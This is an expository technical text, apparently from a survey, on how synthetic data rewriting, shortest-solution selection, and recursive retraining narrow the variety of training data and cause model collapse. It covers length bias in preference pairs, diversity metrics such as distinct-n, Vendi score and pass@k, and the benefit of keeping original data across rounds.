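In the code data, the larger patch is always the worse one. The preference-trained compression variant that Zeng and colleagues tested likewise used only pairs in which the better answer was shorter. If the longer answer is always worse, a model can satisfy every pair by learning to prefer short text, without learning anything about quality. This may be acceptable when a developer wants shorter outputs and checks correctness separately, but it is a bad way to train a general reward model.

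A simple calculation shows what balance requires. Suppose a reward model can use nothing but length, so that r = w × length. Let Δ be the number of words by which the better answer is longer, with a negative value if it is shorter. The average loss is then

L(w) = average of log(1 + e^(−wΔ)),

and its slope at w = 0 is −½ times the average of Δ. Because the curve has a single minimum, the model gains nothing by scoring length exactly when Δ averages zero.

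Having the longer answer win in exactly half the pairs is therefore not enough to stop training from rewarding length. If the better answer is 72 words longer in half the pairs and 12 words shorter in the other half, Δ still averages 30 words. Checking the average Δ within each type of question is also useful, because a model could otherwise learn to favour short answers in maths and long ones in history.

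A balanced dataset combines several kinds of pair.

| Better answer | Worse answer | Winner is |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | Wrong and long | Shorter |
| Correct and long | Wrong and short | Longer |
| Original | Padded version | Shorter |
| Complete | Truncated version | Longer |

*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) uses the first two kinds for models that judge answers to questions about images. It adds a harder case, in which a bare correct answer with no reasoning is paired with a long, persuasive, but wrong solution. Such pairs need to be balanced by pairs in which the longer answer wins, or they introduce the bias they are meant to test.

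Wrong solutions need rewriting as well as correct ones. Fein and colleagues expanded only correct solutions, which suits their test, but a model trained on those pairs could learn that long solutions are correct. Using the same rewriter and prompts to expand and shorten both kinds would prevent this, and would also keep the rewriter's style from indicating which solution is better.

Developers can select a more balanced subset of existing pairs. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) does this before training its reward models, and adds a length penalty to their loss. But balancing can remove useful information, because people sometimes have good reason to prefer the longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 experiment by Bu and colleagues in which balancing the data made scores depend less on length but lowered overall accuracy. On prompts where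 people favoured the longer response, the failure rate more than doubled. Truncation pairs may help, because the longer answer in each pair is preferred for its content.

Balancing length also leaves other shortcuts in place. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined preference pairs whose better and worse answers came from two different models. In one set from the Olmo 2 family, length did little to distinguish the better answers from the worse ones, but training on the pairs still produced a weak student. A simple classifier could separate the two models' answers using only formatting features such as bold type and hash marks. Anyone making preference data can run this check before training. If a classifier given only length and formatting picks the better answer much more than half the time, a student can learn the same shortcut.

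## How one round of rewriting and selection narrows the data

Each model has its own writing habits, so a classifier can tell two models' answers apart by their use of bold type. When one model rewrites a whole dataset, its habits spread to every example and the wording becomes less varied. The data can also lose solution methods or types of problems, for different reasons.

| What narrows | Example | Usual cause |
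|---|---|---|
| Wording | Every Natalia solution begins "May: half of 48 is" | One rewriter writes everything |
| Solution methods | The three-lots method disappears | Selection by length, or a rewriter that swaps an unusual method for a familiar one |
| Kinds of problem | Hard problems become scarce | Filters that reject more solutions to hard problems |

Extra attempts and quotas can bring back hard problems that filtering removed, but they don't restore lost methods or writing styles.

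### The rewriting formula

Let p(r | x) be the probability that an original solution to problem x is r, and let K(r′ | r, x) be the probability that the rewriter turns r into r′. The rewritten data then follows

p′(r′ | x) = Σ p(r | x) K(r′ | r, x),

where the sum runs over all possible originals r.

In a hypothetical problem with three correct methods, method A accounts for 0.6 of the original solutions, B for 0.3 and C for 0.1. A rewriter that always preserves the method leaves these shares unchanged. If a rewriter instead turns half of the C solutions into A solutions, the shares become 0.65, 0.3 and 0.05, even though every rewrite still passes the answer check.

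The formula also limits how different two sources can remain. Suppose people wrote some of the originals and a model wrote the rest, and one rewriter processes them all. No judge can then tell the two sources apart more reliably from the rewrites than from the originals. If a judge could, anyone could sort the originals equally well by rewriting them first and showing the judge the result. In symbols, where p and q are the two sources and pK and qK are their rewritten versions,

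TV(pK, qK) ≤ TV(p, q).

TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities.

Suppose one source uses method A 90% of the time and method C 10% of the time, while another uses each half of the time. The distance between the two distributions is 0.4, and the best possible guess about which source wrote a solution is right 70% of the time. After the rewriter turns half of each source's C solutions into A solutions, the sources use A 95% and 75% of the time. The distance falls to 0.2, and the best guess is right 60% of the time.

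Rewriting can still increase variety if the rewriter varies its phrasing at random, since it can then turn 100 identical originals into 100 different texts. A rewriter that always gives the same output for the same original can't produce more distinct texts than it received. The variety added by random phrasing comes from the rewriter and can't restore differences between the original writers.

### Many writers, one style

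*Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) reports an experiment that shows both effects. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote 300 personal stories, with instructions to improve them and preserve their meaning. Within each story, the vocabulary became more varied. A standard measure of how long a text runs before words start to repeat rose by 53% on average.

Claude's rewrites varied less from story to story than the originals on 45 of 58 features of style, with a median reduction of 26%. The rewriters also made the styles of different groups of writers more similar. They removed many contractions from transcribed speech but few from written recollections, which were already more formal.

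To see whether rewrites kept their authors' styles, van Nuenen matched each rewrite to the original closest to it in style. The match was correct for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% by chance. These low rates aren't all due to narrowing, because matching would also fail if a rewriter shifted every story's style by the same amount and left the differences between stories intact. The reduced spread is more direct evidence of narrowing.

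Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change in style by about a third. The simple instruction to "rewrite" changed the stories about as much as the instruction to "improve" them. Stories leave more room for personal style than maths solutions do, so the effect on shortened solutions may be smaller.

### Keeping only the shortest solution

Selection alone can remove a method from the data. In the example of methods A, B and C, suppose someone samples eight correct solutions to each problem and keeps the shortest. If A is always the shortest method, a solution using A is kept unless all eight use B or C. A's share of the data is therefore 1 − 0.4⁸, or 99.9%. *Correct, Concise and Complete* trains one of its comparison models on the shortest correct solution of eight.

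The effective number of methods summarises the loss:

N = exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the share of method i. Three equally common methods give 3, and a single method gives 1. In the example, the number falls from 2.45 to 1.01.

If the rare method C is the shortest, its share rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. The table compares the two cases for different numbers of samples. In the last two columns, B is the second shortest method and A is the longest.

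| Solutions sampled | Share of A, if A is shortest | Effective number of methods | Share of C, if C is shortest | Effective number of methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 2.45 | 10% | 2.45 |
| 2 | 84% | 1.61 | 19% | 2.84 |
| 4 | 97.4% | 1.13 | 34% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 99.9% | 1.01 | 57% | 2.13 |

Mild selection can increase variety when it favours a rare method, but strong selection reduces variety whether the favoured method is rare or common. In practice, solutions from different methods overlap in length, which weakens the effect. Choosing the shortest solution within each method would avoid this narrowing, provided that someone can label which method each solution uses.

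Longer solutions may also include successful approaches that shorter ones lack. *DeepCompress* (2025) found that shorter responses were more often correct on a single attempt, but that with several attempts, longer responses were usually more likely to include a correct answer. Always keeping the shortest response could therefore lose some coverage of difficult problems.

### Four measures and what they miss

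The simplest measure, often called distinct-n, divides the number of different word sequences in a text by the total number of sequences. For single words, the 24-word Natalia solution scores 0.75 because it contains 18 different words. The measure detects repeated phrases but can't distinguish a new method from a paraphrase of an old one.

Embedding distance is the average difference in meaning between pairs of texts, as estimated from sentence embeddings. It can be small when two texts express the same idea in different words, but it can also be small when they use different methods, a weakness it shares with duplicate removal by meaning.

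The Vendi score turns similarities into an effective number of different texts. It starts with a table of the similarity between every pair of n texts and calculates

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of that table divided by n. The result is 1 if all the texts are identical and n if they have nothing in common. If similarity is 1 for the same method and 0 for different methods, the Vendi score equals the effective number of methods in the table above. In practice, though, the similarities usually come from embeddings. If two solutions use different methods but have a similarity of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, and the pair counts as only 1.22 solutions.

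Pass@k measures what a model can solve. If c of n sampled answers to a problem are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 2 correct answers among 16, pass@8 is 77%. This measure needs answers that someone can check, and it misses the loss of a method when another method still solves the problem. A model that always solved the Natalia problem by halving 48 would score 100%.

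*PLDiv* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) tested such measures on 90 problems, each with two different solutions that reached the same answer. It gradually replaced the steps of the second solution with GPT-5.6's paraphrases of steps from the first, until each pair contained one solution in two wordings.

| Measure | Change after full replacement |
|---|---|
| Different single words | +0.5% |
| Different word pairs | −6.3% |
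| Vendi score | −4.2% |
| PLDiv, loop version | −59.5% |

The last measure treats the two solutions as paths from the question to the answer. Different steps create a loop between the paths, and the loop shrinks as the steps become more alike. The percentages aren't directly comparable because each measure has its own scale. The Vendi score's fall was small but consistent, occurring in 88 of the 90 problems. However, a user could easily dismiss a 4% fall even though a whole method had disappeared. PLDiv is also imprecise, as its loop version explained about 56% of the variation in the number of replaced steps, compared with 32% for the Vendi score.

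The most direct way to check whether rewriting has narrowed a dataset is to label the method used in each of a sample of originals and their rewrites, then count the labels. This takes more work than applying a formula, but it measures the variety of methods directly, while the formulas only estimate it.

### Why comparisons need matching lengths

The 96-word Natalia solution contains 48 different words, a score of 0.50, while the 24-word original scores 0.75. The longer version has more different words but scores lower because longer texts tend to repeat more words. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) found this effect even in artificial texts drawn from a fixed distribution of words. Shortening a dataset can therefore raise its score without adding variety.

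A corrected version, known as EAD, compares the number of different words, D, with the number expected from random drawing:

EAD = D / (V [1 − (1 − 1/V)^C]),

where C is the total number of words and V the size of the vocabulary. The correction matters for large collections. For single short texts it does almost nothing, because random drawing from a vocabulary of 30,000 words rarely repeats one within 96 draws. The two Natalia solutions would still score about 0.75 and 0.50.

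Embedding measures have a related problem in that they can blur differences in meaning. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) explains that an embedding has to fit a long text into the same number of values as a short one, often by averaging.

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends reporting text length with every diversity score. It also describes a crude control for length, which is to cut all texts to the length of the shortest. This is unsuitable for solutions because it could compare a complete shortened version with only the opening of a longer one. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) instead ranks each text against others of the same length, which works better when the originals and rewrites overlap in length.

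Length doesn't explain every difference in variety. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) tested five alternative wordings of its prompts, and all five increased the variety of responses. The largest increase came with responses 26% shorter than usual, and a bias toward short text could have produced that increase. But such a bias can't explain why variety also rose with a wording that made responses three times as long.

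### Where variety falls in training

Training on data from only a few writers can sharply narrow a model's outputs. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (April 2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras traced this narrowing in Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published its intermediate versions. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The Vendi score, a measure of diversity, fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the final models.

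Variety in wording held steady or rose. On a story-writing task, the length-corrected word score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The final models' stories were more similar to each other even though their wording was more varied, so a dataset maker who measured only wording would have reported an improvement.

The next table shows how much embedding distance changed at each training stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance. The Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 went through the same three stages with different data.

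| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Think's fine-tuning data was 2.3 million reasoning traces from two models. Instruct's data came from more sources. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the narrowed Think model and recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. This suggests that more sources help, although the two datasets also differed in other ways, such as whether they contained reasoning traces. Instruct then lost more variety during preference training, and both versions ended at similar levels.

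Versions trained with reinforcement learning alone kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. But they answered only 50% to 61% of GSM8K questions correctly, compared with 93% for Think.

Karouzos and colleagues found that output length didn't explain which models had more varied outputs. They removed the reasoning traces before measuring variety, so their results apply only to final answers. Olmo's training data wasn't made by rewriting existing solutions, so the results are evidence about learning from a few writers in general, rather than from rewrites in particular.

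### Several methods for each problem

A balanced dataset can still teach a student model to use only one method per problem. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, May 2026) showed this with GSM8K solutions, half in ordinary language and half in Python code. One dataset gave only one kind of solution for each problem, while the other gave both.

Both datasets had the same overall mix of code and ordinary-language solutions. When each problem had only one kind, single-attempt accuracy kept improving during training, but pass@k at high k rose at first and then fell sharply. When each problem had both kinds, pass@k fell only slightly. The student trained on one kind per problem assigned a high probability to either code or ordinary language for each question, even though both could work. The other student kept a more even balance between the two.

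Nguyen and colleagues trace the loss to "forks in the road", where several next steps are reasonable and the text doesn't explain why one was chosen. A student that has to predict the chosen step may rely on irrelevant details of the question.

One test of this explanation used chains of simple calculations. When solutions started from the known value, the student had to choose a branch without being given a reason, and pass@k eventually fell. When solutions worked backwards from the target, the student had no branch to choose, and performance stayed nearly perfect. Forward solutions that gave a short reason at each branch also prevented the fall, so the direction itself wasn't the cause.

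If a rewriter shortens a solution by deleting the reason for a step but keeping the step, the rewrite has a fork that the original didn't have. The guided solution to the rook problem has such a fork where it introduces the split into two grids. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test rewritten solutions, but their results are a good reason to keep a short explanation for each choice between methods.

The model could still use some of the methods that had disappeared from its answers. When the researchers made it start its answers with different likely tokens, pass@k recovered considerably. This generally worked better than sampling every token more randomly, especially with 8 to 32 attempts. Varying the first token can help only if the model can still use the method, so it doesn't replace varied data.

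Training on several deliberately different solutions per problem can make a model's solutions more varied on some problems and less varied on others. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) compared models trained this way with a model trained on one solution per problem. The models trained on several solutions gave more varied correct solutions on test problems of middling difficulty, which they solved in 2 to 12 of 16 attempts, but less varied ones on problems they solved at least 13 times.

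### When a model learns from its own common solutions

Self-distillation can narrow a model even without a dataset of rewrites. In one version, the teacher receives one of the student's earlier correct solutions as an example and gives higher probabilities to solutions that resemble it. Most of these examples use common methods, so the teacher usually favors those methods.

Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, derived the result of perfect training. Without an extra penalty for moving away from the starting model, it is

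π*(y | x) ∝ exp( average of log π₀(y | x, d) ),

where π₀ is the starting model, y a solution, and d the example that the teacher sees. The average is over all the examples.

In a made-up example, a student uses method A 80% of the time and method C 20%. The teacher gives A 90% and C 10% after seeing an A solution, but A 40% and C 60% after seeing a C solution. The formula averages the logarithms of these probabilities, so the 10% for C in the more common case lowers C's share sharply, and A rises to 84%. An ordinary average would have left A at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80%. As a result, the next set of examples contains more A solutions.

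An answer check rewards every correct solution equally, so reinforcement learning with perfect training would keep A and C in their original ratio. In practice, reinforcement learning narrows models too, because each update strengthens the correct solutions that happened to appear in the sample.

In their August 2026 review, Robert and Qader separate the causes specific to self-distillation from those that affect any reinforcement learning or repeated training on a model's own output. A teacher that sees the solution adds its own pressure towards narrower data, partly by suppressing doubt, as described earlier. The original method already used the forward KL, which should protect rare solution methods, so the choice of divergence can't fully explain the narrowing.

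The review cites results from Nicolicioiu and colleagues in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's single-attempt accuracy from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered its pass@16 from 83.6% to 78.5%. Yet the self-distilled model was less certain about individual tokens than a model trained with reinforcement learning. Uncertainty about the next token can reflect choices of wording, so it is a poor substitute for measuring pass@k.

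No remedy has become standard. One method in the review adds the forward KL only where the teacher's predictions are uncertain, so that the student keeps several plausible next steps. Robert and Qader also conclude that the example solutions should be diverse as well as correct, and the same advice applies to examples in a rewriting prompt.

### Is the lost variety worth keeping?

A model that makes fewer mistakes will usually give less varied answers, and that loss of variety is harmless. To see how much of the loss was of this kind, Karouzos and colleagues compared the variety of all answers with the variety of correct ones. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, narrowing among correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the total loss, so nearly all of it came from making fewer mistakes. The share from narrowing among correct answers was 57% to 64% on maths and 83% on instructions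 with checkable requirements.

If three methods all give the correct answer, 72, a user who sees only one answer loses nothing when two of the methods disappear. The loss matters more to someone who samples repeatedly. On HumanEval, Think solved 87.7% of problems in one attempt, compared with 81.2% for Instruct, but within 16 attempts Think solved 95.7% and Instruct solved 98.2%.

Voting, which means taking the most common of several answers, also helps more when the answers vary. Two Olmo versions each answered about 49% of a set of algebra problems correctly, but one had twice as much variety among its correct answers. Voting over 16 answers raised accuracy by 15 points for the more varied version and 7 points for the other. The two had different training, so variety may not explain the whole gap.

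A model can be accurate and still keep several methods. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on tic-tac-toe and three variants, for which a program can find every best move. One student learned a single best move for each position, while another learned all of them from the same positions and the same number of training examples. When they reasoned before moving, the students were about equally accurate on positions from training, but the first almost always repeated one move and the second kept several. When they moved without reasoning, the second student was often less accurate than the first.

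Sha and colleagues also calculated the greatest variety possible at each level of accuracy. The students trained on single moves fell well below that maximum, often before they had become accurate, which means that much of their narrowing was unnecessary for their accuracy.

A model needs other methods when its usual one stops working. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained models to find paths through graphs that had both short and long routes to a target. The self-distilled model did well on ordinary graphs, where it could rely on the easy routes. The researchers then broke some of the routes by removing a link from each. The self-distilled model failed even with repeated attempts, while models that had kept more routes could still solve some of the altered graphs.

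## What happens when generated data is fed back repeatedly

Developers can feed generated text back into a model in two ways. In repeated rewriting, a model rewrites a text, then rewrites the result, and so on, without being retrained. In repeated retraining, each new model is trained on the previous model's outputs. Both loops can narrow the data, but in different ways.

### Rewriting one text again and again

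In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in a row, each time starting from the previous paraphrase. The paraphrases tended to settle into a cycle of two, each closely resembling the one two steps earlier, rather than moving further and further from the original. GPT-4o-mini, for example, called the filibuster in the US Senate a "safeguard to prevent" domination by 51 senators, then a "protection to stop" it, then a safeguard again.

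The researchers measured the strength of the cycle with

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂),

where Tᵢ is the i-th paraphrase and d is the edit distance between two texts, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A perfect two-step cycle scores 1. Llama-3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86.

Switching at random among four prompts didn't break the cycle, and neither did alternating among four models. Wang and colleagues conclude that different models converge on the same few wordings. Asking for more varied grammar lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on paragraphs from 0.80 to 0.67. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, didn't break the cycle until the text became nonsense. In another test, the researchers edited 5% of the text after each round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping the positions of words lowered it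 to 0.62.

The experiment's procedure contributed to these cycles because, at each step, the researchers generated ten candidates and kept the most probable one. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycle with little loss of meaning, and Wang and colleagues recommend doing so. Someone who wants five versions of a solution should also consider rewriting the original five separate times, because later rewrites in a chain may be near-copies of earlier ones.

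### How retraining loses rare cases

In a retraining loop, chance alone can remove a rare case, even if every model learns its data perfectly. Suppose a solution method has probability p and the next training set contains M independent samples. The chance that none of them uses the method is

(1 − p)^M.

If a method appears in 1 of every 1,000 outputs on average, a sample of 1,000 outputs has about a 37% chance of not containing it. A model fitted only to a sample without the method may give it a probability of zero, and then no later sample will contain it. A method that survives one round can still be lost in the next. If each round fits a new model only to 1,000 outputs from the previous one, the chance that the method has disappeared is about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten.

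Averaging the method's share over many such loops would hide the loss. The expected share stays at 1 in 1,000 because the method has usually become more common in the loops where it survives.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) shows that this process eventually leaves a single case if each model reproduces its sample exactly. Each case's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share. If methods A, B and C start with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the last model has a 60% chance of using only A and a 10% chance of using only C. This kind of loss does not favour any method beyond its original share, whereas keeping the shortest solution always favours the same method.

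Larger datasets slow the process. The chance that two random solutions use different methods is 1 − Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is the share of method i. Its expected value is multiplied by 1 − 1/M each round. For A, B and C, it starts at 0.54 and falls to about 0.2 after 20 rounds if M is 20, or after 1,000 rounds if M is 1,000. A few rounds with a large dataset therefore do little harm to common methods, but a method with a share near 1/M could disappear in the first round.

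Real networks don't reproduce their samples exactly. They can give some probability to a method missing from the data, which may keep that method from disappearing, but they can also learn rare cases badly even when the data contains them. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish errors caused by finite samples, by a model's limited ability to represent the data, and by imperfect training. These errors can offset one another, but more often they compound.

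### A distribution that shrinks

The same factor, 1 − 1/M, appears when a model fits a normal distribution, or bell curve, to M of its own samples. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is

σ̂² = (1/M) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the sample mean. The samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this estimate is on average too small by a factor of 1 − 1/M. After t generations, the expected variance is

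E[σ_t²] = (1 − 1/M)^t σ₀².

With M = 100, an average of about 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations. A few runs with unusually high variance raise that average. In the median run, only about 13% is left.

Dividing by M − 1 instead of M makes the variance estimate correct on average, so the expected variance never changes. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Each refit multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages one, but a fall outweighs a rise of the same percentage. For example, a 20% fall followed by a 20% rise leaves 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 of the original. The average stays constant only because a shrinking number of runs have ever larger variances. With M = 100, the median run loses almost two-thirds of its variance in 100 generations.

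*Context Collapse*, a master's thesis (Ott, 2025), proves similar results for normal distributions and linear regression. Collapse is almost certain unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the old data stays in the training set.

### The 2024 language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a retraining loop on language models. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the 64 tokens after each block. These continuations formed a new dataset of the same size, which they used to train the next model. They ran the whole loop five times with different random seeds.

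Fine-tuning on real data reduced the first model's perplexity on real text from 115 to 34. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. Models trained only on generated text did worse, losing performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This probably means an increase of 20 to 28 points, since a starting value of 20 wouldn't match the first model's 34. The loss was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data.

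In one example, the prompt was about medieval church towers. The first model continued with a confused passage on architecture, and the ninth-generation model with a list of jackrabbits whose tails were black, white, blue, red and yellow. Overall, the later models wrote more text that the first model was likely to produce, but also more that it would almost never have produced. The loop therefore narrowed the outputs and added new errors. Discouraging repeated phrases didn't help and roughly doubled the perplexity.

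The models wrote their continuations with beam search, which looks for a highly probable text instead of sampling at random. Beam search itself removes many rare continuations, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage random sampling would have done. It also gives little evidence of how large the effect would be in today's much larger models, which developers train on many kinds of data.

### Keeping the old data

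The main reply came from Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They pointed out that earlier studies had mostly replaced the old data in each round, whereas in practice datasets tend to grow. They trained small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. They trained the next model from scratch on either the new collection alone or all the collections so far, including the original.

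The error on held-out stories rose from round to round with replacement, but stayed level or fell with accumulation. By the eighth round of replacement, a 125-million-parameter model was producing made-up words such as "possibilitant". Sampling at a lower temperature made the error rise faster under replacement, which supports the concern about beam search.

The accumulating models also trained on more text, so the researchers ran a control in which the generated data grew just as fast but the older data was still thrown away. The error still rose, though more slowly than with ordinary replacement. Keeping the original collection therefore helped beyond adding more text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written that collection, TinyStories, so the original data didn't have to come from people.

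Linear regression shows why keeping earlier data limits the error. Each new batch of generated data contains random errors, which shift the fitted line. If all the earlier data stays in the training set, the batch from round i makes up 1/i of the data. It therefore shifts the line about 1/i as far as it would alone, which adds about 1/i² to the squared error. The table compares the total errors in units of the error added in the first round.

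| Training data in round i | Error added in round i | Total after 100 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest batch only | 1 | 100 | None |
| Newly generated data only, i times as much | 1/i | 5.2 | None |
| Original data and all batches so far | At most 1/i² | At most 1.63 | π²/6, about 1.64 |

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues later found a similar result for normal distributions, which Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, restate. With n samples per round and no data thrown away, the expected variance settles at a fixed share of its starting value:

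sin(π/√n) / (π/√n).

With n = 100, this is 98.4%. Under replacement, the variance would eventually disappear.

When data accumulates, the training set grows in every round, so each round takes more compute. A variant that takes less compute trains each model on a fixed number of examples drawn from the growing pool. Qiao and colleagues report that this variant reduced the damage in earlier experiments.

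Keeping all the earlier data doesn't protect every detail either. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models called variational autoencoders on photographs of faces. The error still rose when generated data was added to the old data, though far more slowly than when it replaced the old data. The later models still generated faces of both men and women but no longer seemed to produce glasses or other accessories. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite an experiment with a different model and a much smaller dataset, in which quality fell quickly even though the old data was kept.

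*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Barzilai and Shamir that accumulation prevents collapse only under regularity conditions, which are assumptions about how well behaved the model and the fitting procedure are. Zhang and Chen study a program that ranks thousands of variables, such as the activity of different genes, and discards those that seem irrelevant. If a model's labels have reversed the ranking of two variables, more data with the same fault makes the program more likely to produce the wrong order.

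### Eight meanings of "model collapse"

Whether accumulation prevents model collapse depends partly on how collapse is defined. Shumailov and colleagues define it as a degenerative process in which generated data pollutes the next model's training set. In early collapse, the model loses information about the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term for error that grows without limit, however slowly. Qiao and colleagues use it for shrinking variance.

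*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) counts eight definitions of model collapse in the research literature and argues that some of them conflict. Whether a model has collapsed can therefore depend on the definition. The growing, fully generated dataset in the table counts as a collapse under the unlimited-error definition, although its total error after 100 rounds is only about five times that of the first round. A model that stops generating glasses but keeps a low average error hasn't collapsed under that definition, even though it has lost part of the tail and so meets the definition of early collapse.

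For rewritten training data, early collapse is usually the more relevant meaning, because it is a loss of coverage over several generations. Anyone who claims that a procedure "avoids collapse" should therefore say which quantity stayed stable. Rare solution methods may have disappeared even if average error or accuracy did not change.

### When every round makes the same change

Accumulation averages out random errors, but it is much weaker against a rewriter that makes the same change in every round. Take the rewriter that turns half of all C solutions into A solutions, and suppose that each model otherwise copies the shares in its training data. C starts at 10%. With replacement, its share halves every round and is about 0.01% after ten. If all earlier data stays in the pool, C's share of the pool after round t is

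s_t = s_{t−1} [1 − 1 / (2(t + 1))].

This gives 3.4% after ten rounds and 1.1% after 100. The decline gets slower and slower, but it never stops.

A steady supply of new originals stops the decline in C's share of the rewrites. If a fraction α of each round's training data is new originals, that share settles at α/(1 + α) times its starting value. With α at 10%, a share that started at 10% settles at 0.9%.

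In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) prove a similar result for models that generate images by gradually removing noise. For numerical reasons, these models stop slightly before removing all of it, so each generation blurs its training data a little. With a fixed share of fresh data, the loop converges to a mixture of copies blurred once, twice, three times and so on. Broad features survive the blurring much better than fine detail. The drift occurs even if training is otherwise perfect, so reducing random error wouldn't remove it.

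### Selection inside the loop

Selection can also make the same change in every round, and whether that helps depends on the selection standard. An answer check adds outside information about which solutions are correct, so it can stop wrong ones from accumulating. Qiao and colleagues cite work suggesting that with a perfect verifier, repeated training can remain stable and even beat training on the original data alone. However, an answer check doesn't show how common each correct method should be.

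In their own study, Qiao and colleagues examine a verifier with incomplete information. For example, a hospital might judge generated records by their similarity to its own patients, and so tend to reject valid records of patients it rarely sees. They prove, for normal distributions, that repeatedly selecting the samples closest to one target drives the variance toward zero, even if all the old data stays in the pool. The variance falls as a power of the number of rounds, as C's share does in the accumulating pool.

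Simulations with other distributions gave similar results. The table shows, after 200 rounds, a distribution made of several groups of unequal size. Spread is relative to its starting value, and sample sizes are per round.

| Procedure | Spread left, 100 samples | Smallest group, 100 samples | Spread left, 500 samples | Smallest group, 500 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulate | 97% | 28% | 100% | 24% |
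| Accumulate and select | 7% | 16% | 7% | 16% |
| Replace | 8% | 0% | 56% | 21% |
| Replace and select | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Larger samples protected the smallest group from replacement when there was no selection, but made almost no difference when there was, because chance was no longer the main cause of the loss.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B repeatedly on news summaries. They kept the generated summaries that shared the most words with reference texts about technology. These models did worse on other topics than models trained on randomly chosen summaries, and the gap appeared in the early rounds. This was a small test with one older model, but it is the study's closest test to text rewriting.

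In experiments with generated images, selection reduced the damage when the reference images were a balanced sample. With skewed references, two of three standard selection methods did worse than random choice on a collection of ten kinds of object, but all three did better than random choice on faces. Qiao and colleagues suggest that faces are so similar in structure that even a biased sample captures most of what matters. Combining information from ten separate reference sets gave better image quality than random choice on all three image collections.

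A dataset maker could cause the same problem by scoring rewrites for similarity to a small set of reference solutions. If the reference solutions to the Natalia problem all halve 48 and add the result to 48, a valid solution that multiplies 24 by three will score badly in every round. The reference set should cover the methods the data is meant to preserve, or the score should compare only solutions that use the same method.

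### Forecasting which cases will disappear

Running many complete loops to test whether a rare case survives requires a lot of compute. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) forecast the outcome of six rounds mostly from models trained for a single round. They count a loop as failed if the final model gives the core of a rare group, meaning its most typical members, less than half the core's original share.

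The forecast has three parts:

1. Calculate how likely each possible number of rare examples is in the next training set, given the mix of fresh and generated data.
2. Train many separate models, one round each, on sets with different numbers of rare examples, and measure how much of the rare group each model reproduces.
3. Chain the results together over six rounds.

In symbols, the risk of failure is

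R = μ P₀ P₁ P₂ P₃ P₄ P₅ h,

where μ holds the probabilities of the starting counts, each P holds the probabilities of moving from one count to another, and h is the chance of failure for each final count.

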